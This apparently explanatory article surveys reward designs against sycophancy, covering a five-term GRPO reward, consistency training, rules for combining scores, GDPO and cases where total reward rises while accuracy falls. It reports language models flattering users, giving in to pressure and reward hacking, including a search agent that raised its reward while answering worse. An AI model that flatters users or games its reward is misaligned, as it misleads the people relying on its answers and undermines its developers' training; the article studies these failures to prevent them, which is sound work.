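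A model that believed every note would get a perfect updating rate, because all the notes supported the right answer. A designer should add notes that are wrong or irrelevant. Who supplies the evidence also matters, since all four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected fewer mistakes when the user presented the same note as their own opinion.

### A reward with five terms

*Pressure, What Pressure?* describes a GRPO reward meant to teach a model to stay steady under pressure while remaining open to evidence, mainly by giving it opposite evidence on the same question. For example, one version of a prompt about whether governments should introduce a universal basic income cites a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working and felt better. The other version cites a study finding that such schemes reduce the supply of labour, and an estimate of their enormous cost.

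The model first answers each version with no user opinion, giving two baseline replies. The researchers kept a question only if its baselines clearly contradicted each other, and collected 800 such questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion. They then added a user who always favours the same side, speaking as a student, an experienced economist or a Nobel laureate. A model that always agrees with the laureate contradicts one of the baselines, and so does a model that always gives the same answer.

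A small classifier compares each new reply with the baseline for the same evidence. It estimates the probabilities that the baseline implies the reply, contradicts it, or does neither. The reward has five terms:

- **Pressure resistance** is 1 minus the probability of contradiction.
- **Context fidelity** is the probability that the baseline implies the reply.
- **Position consistency** applies only when the evidence goes against the user. It is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, so a reply that takes no position scores about 0.
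- **Agreement suppression** is a penalty. It is the probability that the user's opinion implies the reply, plus 1 if the reply contains hedging phrases.
- **Factual correctness** applies only to mathematics and physics, and uses the same formula as context fidelity.

The reward is a weighted sum of these terms. On opinion questions, the weight for factual correctness is added to the weight for pressure resistance. In the invented example below, every weight starts at 1, so pressure resistance has a weight of 2. The laureate favours a basic income, but the evidence is against it.

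| Reply | Pressure resistance | Context fidelity | Position consistency | Agreement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the scheme because of its cost | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Finds merit on both sides | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Agrees with the laureate | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −1.6 |

Pressure resistance alone would barely distinguish the first two replies. The other terms give the reply that follows the evidence a clear lead.

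The reward works less well when the evidence supports the user. A short reply that simply agrees might then earn 0.8 for context fidelity but lose 0.8 to the agreement penalty. With these weights, its total is 2.0, the same as a reply so vague that it scores 0 on both. A designer could avoid this by applying the penalty only when the evidence goes against the user.

The factual correctness term compares the reply with the model's answer without pressure, not with known facts, so if that baseline answer is wrong, training rewards the model for repeating the mistake. The term has the same formula as context fidelity, so it only gives context fidelity more weight on factual questions. The reward has four distinct terms as a result, and a designer who wants accuracy still needs a separate check against known answers or sources.

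### What each term contributed

To see what each term did, the researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B with one term left out at a time.

| Term left out | Change under pressure (lower is better) | Faithfulness to evidence (higher is better) | Response to opposite evidence (higher is better) | Agreement and hedging (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0 |
| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
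| Context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0 |
| Agreement suppression | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0 |

Removing each term mainly worsened a different measure, which suggests that the terms serve different purposes. The exception was factual correctness. Removing either it or context fidelity mainly lowered faithfulness to evidence, but removing context fidelity had the larger effect.

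The two middle columns are hard to trust. In an appendix, the researchers test their measures on artificial replies. The faithfulness score is 0.748 for deliberately sycophantic replies and 0.001 for ideal ones, the reverse of what the table's heading implies. They also define the response to opposite evidence as an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative, yet report a value of −0.78 at one stage of training. The results for pressure resistance and agreement suppression are clearer.

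Even there, the benefit over the original model is smaller than it looks in the table. Before any training, Llama's change under pressure on factual questions was 0.030. Fine-tuning on the baseline replies to prepare the model for GRPO raised it to 0.143, and GRPO brought it back down to 0.031. On opinion questions, the change fell from 0.068 to 0.031 over the whole process.

The stronger result comes from SycophancyEval, a separate test based on work by Sharma and colleagues. The table shows how often five models accepted a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. The training data did not contain this form of pressure.

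| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% | 58.9% |

The falls of 16 to 17 points are substantial, but every model still gave in more than half the time. The falls are surprisingly similar for a test with only 200 questions. With one yes-or-no verdict per question, every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%, but only the Llama 3.1 figures are. Averaging several runs could explain the others, but an independent replication would be valuable.

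When users only asked whether the model was sure, sycophancy fell by 0 to 4 points from rates that were already low. On another test, the trained model got better at avoiding needless validation and indirectness, but not at challenging a user's framing of a problem or judging users' moral conduct. The last two require the model to question a premise, which none of the five terms rewards.

The method also relies on separating evidence from pressure. In training, the evidence comes in its own passage, and the user gives only an opinion and a title. Real users mix the two. For example, a nurse might dispute a dose and quote the label. A designer could add prompts in which the user supplies the evidence, with baselines that account for that evidence.

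### How consistency training can entrench a fault

Pres and colleagues argue more broadly for training models to be consistent. Ordinary training scores replies one at a time, so it can miss faults that appear only when replies are compared. They also argue that judging whether two replies agree is easier than writing a correct reply, so language models can do the judging at scale. They would add a weighted consistency score to an ordinary training objective. A model trained on that score alone could maximise it with replies too cautious to contradict anything. They accept that consistency can make a model harmfully rigid, and don't want models to be perfectly consistent.

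*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a more specific danger. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned models to have a known fault, such as sycophancy or reward hacking. They then applied one of seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again. Five kinds had the model produce new training replies, for example by writing several and keeping the one it was most confident in. The other two were BCT and ACT. The study covered four faults, seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 602 runs.

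Across models and methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, while sycophancy fell in 25%. BCT and ACT had the largest effects. BCT lowered reward hacking by an average of 48.5 points and raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0, though that rise could be due to chance. ACT lowered reward hacking by an average of 55.2 points and raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens a model's consistent behaviors and weakens its erratic ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing test cases or repeating a question to inflate a count. In a control experiment that partly supports this explanation, fine-tuning a model on its single most likely reply to each prompt, with no selection or revision, lowered reward hacking but hardly changed sycophancy,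 while four of the five methods that did select or revise replies raised sycophancy by 4 to 8 points.

These results may not apply to a finished chatbot. The researchers induced sycophancy with only about 20 arithmetic examples, in which users gave correct answers and the model confirmed them. The five reply-producing methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but had almost no effect in the version trained as a chatbot. The benefit for reward hacking was not reliable either. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average.

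BCT and ACT also seem to have damaged the models. Models trained with them averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Some of the fall in reward hacking may therefore have come from this loss of ability.

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that it increases it. These findings are compatible because the two studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary chatbots, whose replies to prompts without hints were usually not sycophantic, so training the models to copy those replies spread good behaviour to prompts with hints. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic. According to them, these models' replies were often sycophantic even without hints, so training reinforced the sycophancy.

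That explanation fits the five reply-producing methods better than BCT and ACT. In the example for those two, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and doesn't include a user's answer for the model to agree with. The damage to the models may better explain the results for BCT and ACT, since a model that can no longer do the arithmetic can't correct a user's mistake.

Africa and Mani advise reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. A designer can also check the clean replies for accuracy and train only on those that pass, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes more consistently.

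## Combining the scores into one training signal

GRPO and PPO both require one number for each reply, so a designer who scores accuracy, creativity, consistency and approval separately must combine the scores. The rule for combining them is called a scalarisation. It determines, among other things, whether a high approval score can make up for a low accuracy score.

In a hypothetical example, a user who holds a false belief gets two replies. One flatters the user and confirms the belief, and scores 0.9 for approval and 0.2 for accuracy. The other is plain and correct, and scores 0.5 for approval and 0.9 for accuracy.

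### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

If approval has weight $w$ and accuracy has weight $1-w$, the false reply scores $0.2 + 0.7w$ and the correct one scores $0.9 - 0.4w$. The false reply scores higher when $w$ is above about 0.64. At a weight of 0.7, for example, it scores 0.69 and the correct reply scores 0.62.

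In a weighted sum, a gain in one score offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. If approval has a weight of 0.7 and accuracy 0.3, an extra 0.1 of approval makes up for losing 0.23 of accuracy, whether the reply was nearly perfect or mostly false. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the consequence for rubrics, where a reply that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. If accuracy is worth 5 points and six style criteria are worth 1 point each, a false reply that meets all six style criteria outscores a correct reply that meets none of them by 6 points to 5.

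A weighted sum can also miss outcomes on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse. Suppose a third reply is tactful but only half right, with 0.7 for approval and 0.5 for accuracy. Neither of the other two beats it on both scores, so it is on the front. Yet no weight gives it the highest total. Its total is $0.5 + 0.2w$, which is 0.63 at the weight where the other two tie on 0.65, and at every other weight one of them is ahead of it. On a plot of accuracy against approval, the half-right reply lies below the straight line joining the other two. A weighted sum can't select points like this, which lie on a non-convex part of the front.

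The dent matters less if the policy can choose at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when random choice is allowed, but can miss some when policies must always act the same way in the same situation. In the example, a policy that tosses a coin between the false reply and the correct one averages 0.7 for approval and 0.55 for accuracy, which is at least as good as the half-right reply on both. Language models do sample their replies at random, so a weighted sum can reach every policy that is Pareto-optimal in its average scores.

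But each user gets only one reply, so a chatbot that gives half its users a correct answer and the other half a flattering falsehood may well be worse than its average score suggests. A designer who cares about every reply needs a rule that penalizes very low accuracy scores more than proportionately.

Weighted sums can also make it hard to get a chosen mixture of replies. At the weight where the two replies tie, every mixture of them earns the same total, and a slightly different weight makes one of them win outright. Qiu and colleagues consider this a weakness even when the model can choose between replies at random, because there is no weight at which a particular mixture is the single best option. In language-model training, the KL penalty makes the switch from one reply to the other more gradual.

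### Products and worst-score rules

A product makes a low score harder to offset:

$$R = \prod_i r_i^{\,w_i}$$

With both exponents set to 1, the correct reply scores 0.45 and the false one 0.18. With exponents of $w$ for approval and $1-w$ for accuracy, the false reply scores higher only when $w$ is above about 0.72. Multiplying the scores assumes that none is negative and that a score of zero means the reply is worthless. DARLING relies on this when it multiplies quality by diversity to keep gibberish from scoring well.

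*CARE* (2026) describes a stricter use of multiplication. It multiplies an ordinary rubric reward by yes-or-no checks for known ways of gaming the rubric, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. This suits faults that nothing should excuse, but a good reply gets no reward if a judge wrongly finds even one violation.

Another approach looks only at the worst score. Its simplest form, the minimum of the scores, gives the false reply 0.2 and the correct one 0.5. Tchebycheff scalarisation, named after the Russian mathematician, adds weights and an ideal value $z_i$ for each score. Training then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

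$$\max_i\; w_i\,(z_i - r_i)$$

With ideal values of 1 and an approval weight of 0.6, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.32 for the false reply, 0.30 for the correct one and 0.20 for the half-right one. The rule therefore selects the half-right reply, which a weighted sum could never choose. Qiu and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, minimising the largest weighted shortfall in a policy's average scores can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether deterministic or random.

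This rule can reach more of the Pareto front than the weighted sum, but that doesn't mean it protects accuracy. If only the false and correct replies are available, it picks the false one once the weight on approval passes 0.62, a slightly lower threshold than under the weighted sum. This happens because a heavy weight on approval makes the correct reply's low approval score count as the worst shortfall.

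The plain Tchebycheff rule is also awkward to train with, because only the criterion with the largest shortfall affects the reward, and that criterion can change abruptly. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026), a robotics paper, describes weighted sums as stable but unable to reach dents in the front, and the plain Tchebycheff rule as able to reach them but often unstable. A smooth version gives the other criteria some influence too. It did best on strongly dented fronts in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies with several objectives. The smooth version still needs ideal values, which are not known in advance, so *GraphAllocBench* estimates them during training. A chatbot designer whose scores run from 0 to 1 could use 1 as the ideal, but a plain factual answer may never score close to 1 for approval.

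### Conditioned rewards

A conditioned reward counts only if another score has passed a threshold. If approval $p$ counts only when accuracy $a$ reaches $t$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-w)\,a + w\,p & \text{if } a \ge t \\ (1-w)\,a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6 and a weight of 0.7, the false reply gets no credit for approval and scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while the correct reply still scores 0.62. The false reply scores lower than the correct one whatever the weight on approval.

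| Rule | False reply at approval weight 0.7 | Correct reply at approval weight 0.7 | False reply wins when the weight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Weighted product | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Tchebycheff (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Approval conditioned on accuracy | 0.06 | 0.62 | never |

The protection ends once a reply reaches the threshold. A reply with 0.6 for accuracy and 0.95 for approval would earn 0.85 and easily beat the correct reply, so training may teach the model to be only accurate enough to reach the threshold. The threshold also magnifies the effect of errors in the accuracy score. If a judge mistakenly gives the false reply 0.6 for accuracy, that reply's reward jumps from 0.06 to 0.81. Switching to a more lenient judge can have a similar effect.

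*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a threshold to a whole rubric. Its reward is a weighted sum that drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Other conditions set both an upper and a lower limit. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models at Apple to describe images and counted the score for good writing only when the description's length was within a set range of a reference description's. This stops a model from raising its other scores by writing far too much or too little.

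### A gate that opens gradually

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning with a few GPUs, describes in detail how a weighted sum went wrong. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The reward added five terms: one for the correctness of the answer, one for its support in the retrieved passages, and penalties for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

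Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to look like a careful researcher without getting more answers right. Training collapsed around step 1,300. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting replies short and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

Verma then multiplied the other four terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

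$$R = a + a\,\sigma(a)\,B$$

Here $a$ measures how much the answer overlaps with the right one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $B$ is the total of the other terms. The gate $a\,\sigma(a)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Unlike a sharp threshold, it gives a nearly right answer some credit for good behaviour. Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, and that a comparison run without it got worse. The evidence comes from one agent, but the failure is what one would expect from a weighted sum.

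Because the gate in this formula also multiplies the penalties, a wrong answer incurs none of them. If a chatbot's penalty for flattery were placed behind an accuracy gate, it would not apply to flattering replies that were false. It is safer to gate only the bonuses and apply the penalties to every reply.

A gate can also leave the model with little to learn from. If nearly every answer to a hard question is wrong, the gate stays shut and the other terms have no effect. Verma recommends fine-tuning on sample answers first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions. Creative prompts need a different condition because a story has no factual accuracy to check. The designer could instead make the novelty bonus depend on whether the reply is coherent and follows the request.

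### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

A designer may find it easier to state a minimum than a weight. The instruction might be to maximise approval as long as average accuracy is at least $\theta$. The usual method turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}[p] + \mu\,(\mathbb{E}[a] - \theta), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

and adjusts the multiplier $\mu$ during training. When average accuracy is below the minimum, $\mu$ rises and accuracy counts for more. When accuracy is above it, $\mu$ falls, eventually to zero. Training in effect looks for the weight that meets the minimum.

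The minimum applies to average accuracy, so it is much weaker than a conditioned reward with the same threshold. If the average must be at least 0.6, the policy with the highest approval in the two-reply example gives the false reply 43% of the time, since 0.43 × 0.2 + 0.57 × 0.9 is about 0.6. The multiplier settles at 0.57, which is equivalent to giving approval a weight of 0.64. The two replies tie at that weight, so a small change in the multiplier makes the policy favour one or the other. This helps to explain why such methods often oscillate or meet their constraints only loosely, a problem noted in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025). The dissertation develops an alternative for language models that also keeps secondary objectives above adjustable thresholds but calculates each update with an exact formula.

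A constraint can also set a maximum for a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for overlap with the wording of a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. As training raised either reward, a separate measure of quality rose at first and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues called this turning point the proxy point and used constraints to raise each reward to its proxy point and no further.

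They also found that the best stopping point for the two rewards together differed from the best point for each one alone, because the rewards were correlated. Limits set for one criterion at a time may therefore be wrong for the combination.

Capping the reward for approval is appealing because a designer could let training make replies more pleasant only up to the level at which accuracy or helpfulness begins to fall. Finding that level requires a trusted measure of quality during training. Moskovitz and colleagues approximated human judgement with a mixture of automatic measures of wording and variety, which could not detect a false claim.

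### Whether the choice of rule matters

Early evidence suggested that the choice of rule matters little. In 2024, Williams described seven rules for combining the scores from his preference models, including a weighted sum, the worst score, the median and a product. The six he tested predicted human preferences about equally well. He also trained models with different rules, and GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of their replies showed no difference distinguishable from noise. All of the rules did better than a single reward model.

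That finding is narrow. The training comparison used a version of GPT-2, and the judge picked the better reply overall, so it could have missed that a rule made replies more pleasant but less accurate. Rules also tend to give similar results when the scores rise and fall together. They differ most on replies like the flattering falsehood, which scores very high on one measure and very low on another, so a test for sycophancy should include many such replies.

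### How GRPO can blur several rewards

Once a rule has produced a total, GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed at Nvidia that this step can erase differences between rewards. Suppose a model writes two replies to a prompt and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards, so that totals run from 0 to 2. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whenever the totals differ at all. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

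$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is reward $k$ for reply $j$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. The table leaves out this step.

| Totals of the two replies | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
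|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GDPO therefore reinforces a reply more strongly when it beats the other on both criteria. Liu and colleagues also give an example in which three replies each earn exactly one of the two rewards. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel out, so GDPO can't separate those replies either, although Liu and colleagues write that it would give them non-zero advantages.

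The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming. The tool-use experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the other two used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
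| AIME mathematics: replies over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming: tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| CodeContests programming: replies over the length limit | 83.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong replies than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10. On AIME, a difficult school competition, both methods made all three models less accurate, so GDPO's advantage there was a smaller drop in accuracy. When the programming reward included a third term for code that runs without errors, code from the two methods passed about the same number of tests, and GDPO's code had fewer bugs.

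Programs checked all of these rewards, none of which measured approval or taste. Ye and colleagues used graded scores for correctness, coverage and writing quality, which are closer to the criteria for a chatbot. They too found that normalising each score separately worked better than GRPO.

Graded scores bring a new risk, however. Suppose a correct reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.50 for approval, while a false one scores 0 and 0.51. If the designer adds the scores before rescaling them, the correct reply wins by a wide margin. GDPO rescales both gaps to the same size, so with equal weights the two replies get the same advantage. In the earlier pair of replies, the false one would win under GDPO once approval's weight passed 0.5, compared with 0.64 under the plain sum. Larger groups soften this effect but don't remove it. Making approval conditional on accuracy removes it, because the false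 reply's approval score becomes zero.

Other researchers have had less success with separate normalisation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language-model agents rewarded for predicting what would happen next, traces a collapse in training to dividing by each group's standard deviation. It also found that separate normalisation underperformed, and it recommends subtracting the average without dividing. Verma also lists GDPO among the ideas that failed. Yet when Liu and colleagues dropped the division from GRPO, their tool-use model got the required format right 0% of the time. A designer probably has to compare all three versions on the actual rewards.

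### Why a larger weight may not protect accuracy

Liu and colleagues found that giving accuracy a larger weight often fails to prioritize it when the other criterion is much easier to satisfy. In their mathematics runs, the model could earn one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. It reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first.

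They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME replies changed by at most 1.3 percentage points and did not always rise. The model clearly began to write longer replies again only at 0.25.

Suppose a change in style raises approval by 0.4 and lowers accuracy by 0.05. With a weight of $w$ on approval and $1-w$ on accuracy, the change raises the combined score whenever $0.4w$ exceeds $0.05(1-w)$, which is true for any $w$ above 0.11. Cutting approval's weight from 0.5 to 0.25 would therefore slow the change but not reverse it. The threshold depends on how much approval the change gains relative to the accuracy it loses, which a designer seldom knows in advance. The effect is not universal, since hearts and helpfulness both shifted gradually when Meta changed its approval weight.

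GRPO can weaken the protection further. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) notes that when every reply in a group earns the same main reward, dividing by the standard deviation nearly cancels the weight on the secondary reward. If four replies are all correct, their approval scores alone determine the advantages, and a weight of 0.01 gives almost the same result as a weight of 1. If all four are wrong, training reinforces the wrong replies with higher approval scores. GDPO applies the weight after this division, so the division doesn't cancel it.

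The same property can also help, because the model learns nothing from a group whose replies all earn the same reward, and a second criterion can supply a difference to learn from. Verma found that training on correctness alone collapsed under conditions in which the gated reward with five terms kept working. If the second criterion is approval, though, a designer would want that signal only in groups where the replies are correct, which a condition on accuracy ensures.

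Liu and colleagues then tested such a condition. The model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, plain | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME replies over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC accuracy | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
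| Olympiad accuracy | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |

With GDPO, the condition raised accuracy on three of the five tests, including AIME, where accuracy went from below the starting model's to above it. Nearly nine in ten AIME replies still stayed within the limit. With GRPO, the condition raised accuracy only on AIME and slightly lowered it on three other tests, so conditioning alone doesn't fully solve the problem.

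Weights became more useful once the condition was in place, because lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 then steadily relaxed the limit. This suggests using a condition to decide which criterion comes first, and weights to make finer adjustments among the replies that meet the condition.

Length is only a stand-in for approval here. Both are probably easier to raise than accuracy, since complimenting a user takes less skill than answering correctly. But a program can measure length exactly, whereas approval is estimated by a model whose errors a policy can exploit. The benefit of conditioning may therefore be larger or smaller for approval than it was for length.

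### Who sets the weights

In most chatbots, the developer sets the balance between the scores during training, and every user gets the same one. This is simple to test and makes one organisation clearly responsible for the result. But it also imposes a single compromise on people who want different things and on very different tasks.

Weights can instead depend on the request. ArmoRM sets them with a gating network trained on preference data. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric for each prompt and marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Accuracy could then be an essential criterion for a question about a medicine's dose, and wit could be one for a limerick request.

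Requests don't always fit one category. A user who wants a cheerful line about lightning for a hiking leaflet is asking for creative writing, but hikers may act on it. A system that classed the request as creative and dropped the accuracy criterion would reward the line even if it repeated a myth. It makes more sense to score accuracy whenever somebody will rely on a claim, whatever the form of the text.

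A third possibility is to let users choose the balance when they use the model. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained a single Llama model to take a list of weights before the prompt. Each weight follows a label for its reward, and the weights add up to 1. A user who wants a fairly serious answer might set humour to 0.2 and helpfulness to 0.8.

During training, the researchers used 11 weightings of two rewards, ranging from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other. The model tried to maximise the weighted rewards, and lost reward if its average scores strayed too far from the weights. A weight of 0.8 therefore also acts as a target score of 0.8, which makes sense only if the rewards use a similar scale. The method needs one training run, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

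They tested humour against helpfulness, and harmlessness against helpfulness. In both cases, the balance between the two rewards followed the order of the weights perfectly. Some of the rival methods did this too, but He and colleagues' model also reached better combinations of scores. On a standard measure of how much of the range of possible outcomes a method covers, it scored 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, against 6.8 for the best rival, and 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 9.3. It also handled weights it had not seen in training, although these all lay between weights it had seen. In a simple game in which an agent collects fish and wood, ordinary weighted-sum training often favoured one resource almost regardless of the weights, while the new method followed them.

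Reward models did all the scoring, so people might not notice the same differences. The main tests also did not include accuracy. The range of settings included a weight of zero on harmlessness, so a product that exposed the full range would let any user switch that criterion off. A developer could avoid this by letting users adjust humour, warmth, length and originality while requiring accuracy and safety at every setting.

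### Is it paternalistic to override what users like?

Reducing the weight on approval, or overriding the negative weight that Williams found for less sycophantic replies, means training a model against some of what people enjoy. A critic might call this paternalistic, because most users are adults who know their own lives better than a software company does, and some want encouragement more than correction. Fixed preferences chosen by developers are also a limitation of current models, according to He and colleagues.

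The usual reply is that liking an answer in the moment differs from judging it to be in one's interest. A thumbs-up records a reaction that takes a second or two, often before the user could find out whether the answer was true. Someone who asks whether muscle turns into fat presumably wants to know, so an answer that falsely confirms the belief defeats the purpose of the question, though it may please them. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this reply some support, since participants preferred the answers that left them surer of themselves and less willing to repair a relationship.

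If developers may discount whatever users like by appealing to users' considered interests, they can justify almost any preference of their own, including one for a preachy or discouraging chatbot. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would have wanted after learning how the replies had affected them. Developers who rely on considered interests should look for evidence of them, for example by showing users which of two replies was false and then asking which they would rather have received.

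The objection is also weaker against a reward than against a refusal. Users who press a heart aren't asking for a less accurate chatbot, and their reactions affect other people because the company trains one model on everyone's reactions. A user who enjoys flattery helps make the model flatter users who don't. The model's answers also affect people outside the conversation, such as the hikers who read the leaflet or the other person in a quarrel.

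The strength of the objection therefore depends on the criterion. It is strong for tone, humour and originality, which are mostly matters of the user's taste, and adjustable weights would address it there. It is weak for factual claims, because a user who asks a question has shown an interest in the answer. A person who asks for comfort can get a warm reply without false claims, and someone who wants an invented story can say so. The hard cases are judgements such as whether a business plan is sensible or who was at fault in a quarrel. What the developer calls accuracy in these cases is partly opinion, and a high threshold would impose that opinion on everyone.

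## Checking that no criterion declines during and after training

A combined reward can keep rising while one of the scores in it falls. Lu and Jiang (2026) call this cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. On one small model, it appeared with eight of the nine methods they tried for combining scores, and with the ninth the model never learned the task. A designer therefore has to watch each score separately as well as choose a sensible rule for combining them.

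### How the total can rise while accuracy falls

The covariance identity that predicts whether a reward increases sycophancy applies to any criterion in a combined reward $R$. Over a small training step of size $\eta$, the average score on criterion $m$ changes by about

$$\eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, R) = \eta \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where the second form holds for a weighted sum. A criterion's own weight always helps it, because its covariance with itself can't be negative. The other terms can outweigh that help if replies that do well on the criterion tend to do badly on the rest.

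When each reply is scored as simply right or wrong, accuracy rises as long as correct replies have a higher combined score than the average reply. That average changes during training, so accuracy can rise at first and fall later. Suppose a user holds a false belief and the model writes three kinds of reply. Muddled replies score 0 for both accuracy and approval, plain corrections score 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and flattering falsehoods score 0 for accuracy and 1 for approval. With weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on approval, their combined scores are 0, 0.58 and 0.70. The table shows the ideal trained policy at increasing optimisation strength (1/β).

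| Optimisation strength | Muddled | Correct | Flattering and false | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 9% | 54% | 37% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1% | 47% | 52% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0.67 |

At first, corrections are compared mostly with muddled replies, and accuracy more than triples. Once the muddled replies are nearly gone, the average total passes 0.58 and corrections score below average, so further training removes them and accuracy falls. The total rises throughout, and accuracy still ends higher than it began, so comparing only the first and last models would show an improvement. Detecting the decline requires comparing final accuracy with its highest value during training.

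### Accuracy, brevity and clarity in mathematics

Lu and Jiang's main experiment rewarded three qualities in answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Programs scored each quality as 0 or 1. Accuracy meant the final answer matched the known one. Clarity meant the reply marked its final answer and showed some structure, such as two numbered steps or words like "first" and "then". Brevity meant the reply was shorter than the average of all replies so far in training.

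The researchers compared nine ways of combining the scores. Five work on the rewards, including a plain weighted sum, a smooth Tchebycheff rule and constraints with adjustable penalties. The other four work on the gradients, which are the changes that training on each criterion alone would make to the model's parameters.

When trained with the plain weighted sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from solving 2% of the test problems to about 50%, then fell to 36%. Over the same run, its replies shrank from 989 tokens to 113, and almost all of them earned the clarity point. The worst of the nine methods lost 42 percentage points from its peak.

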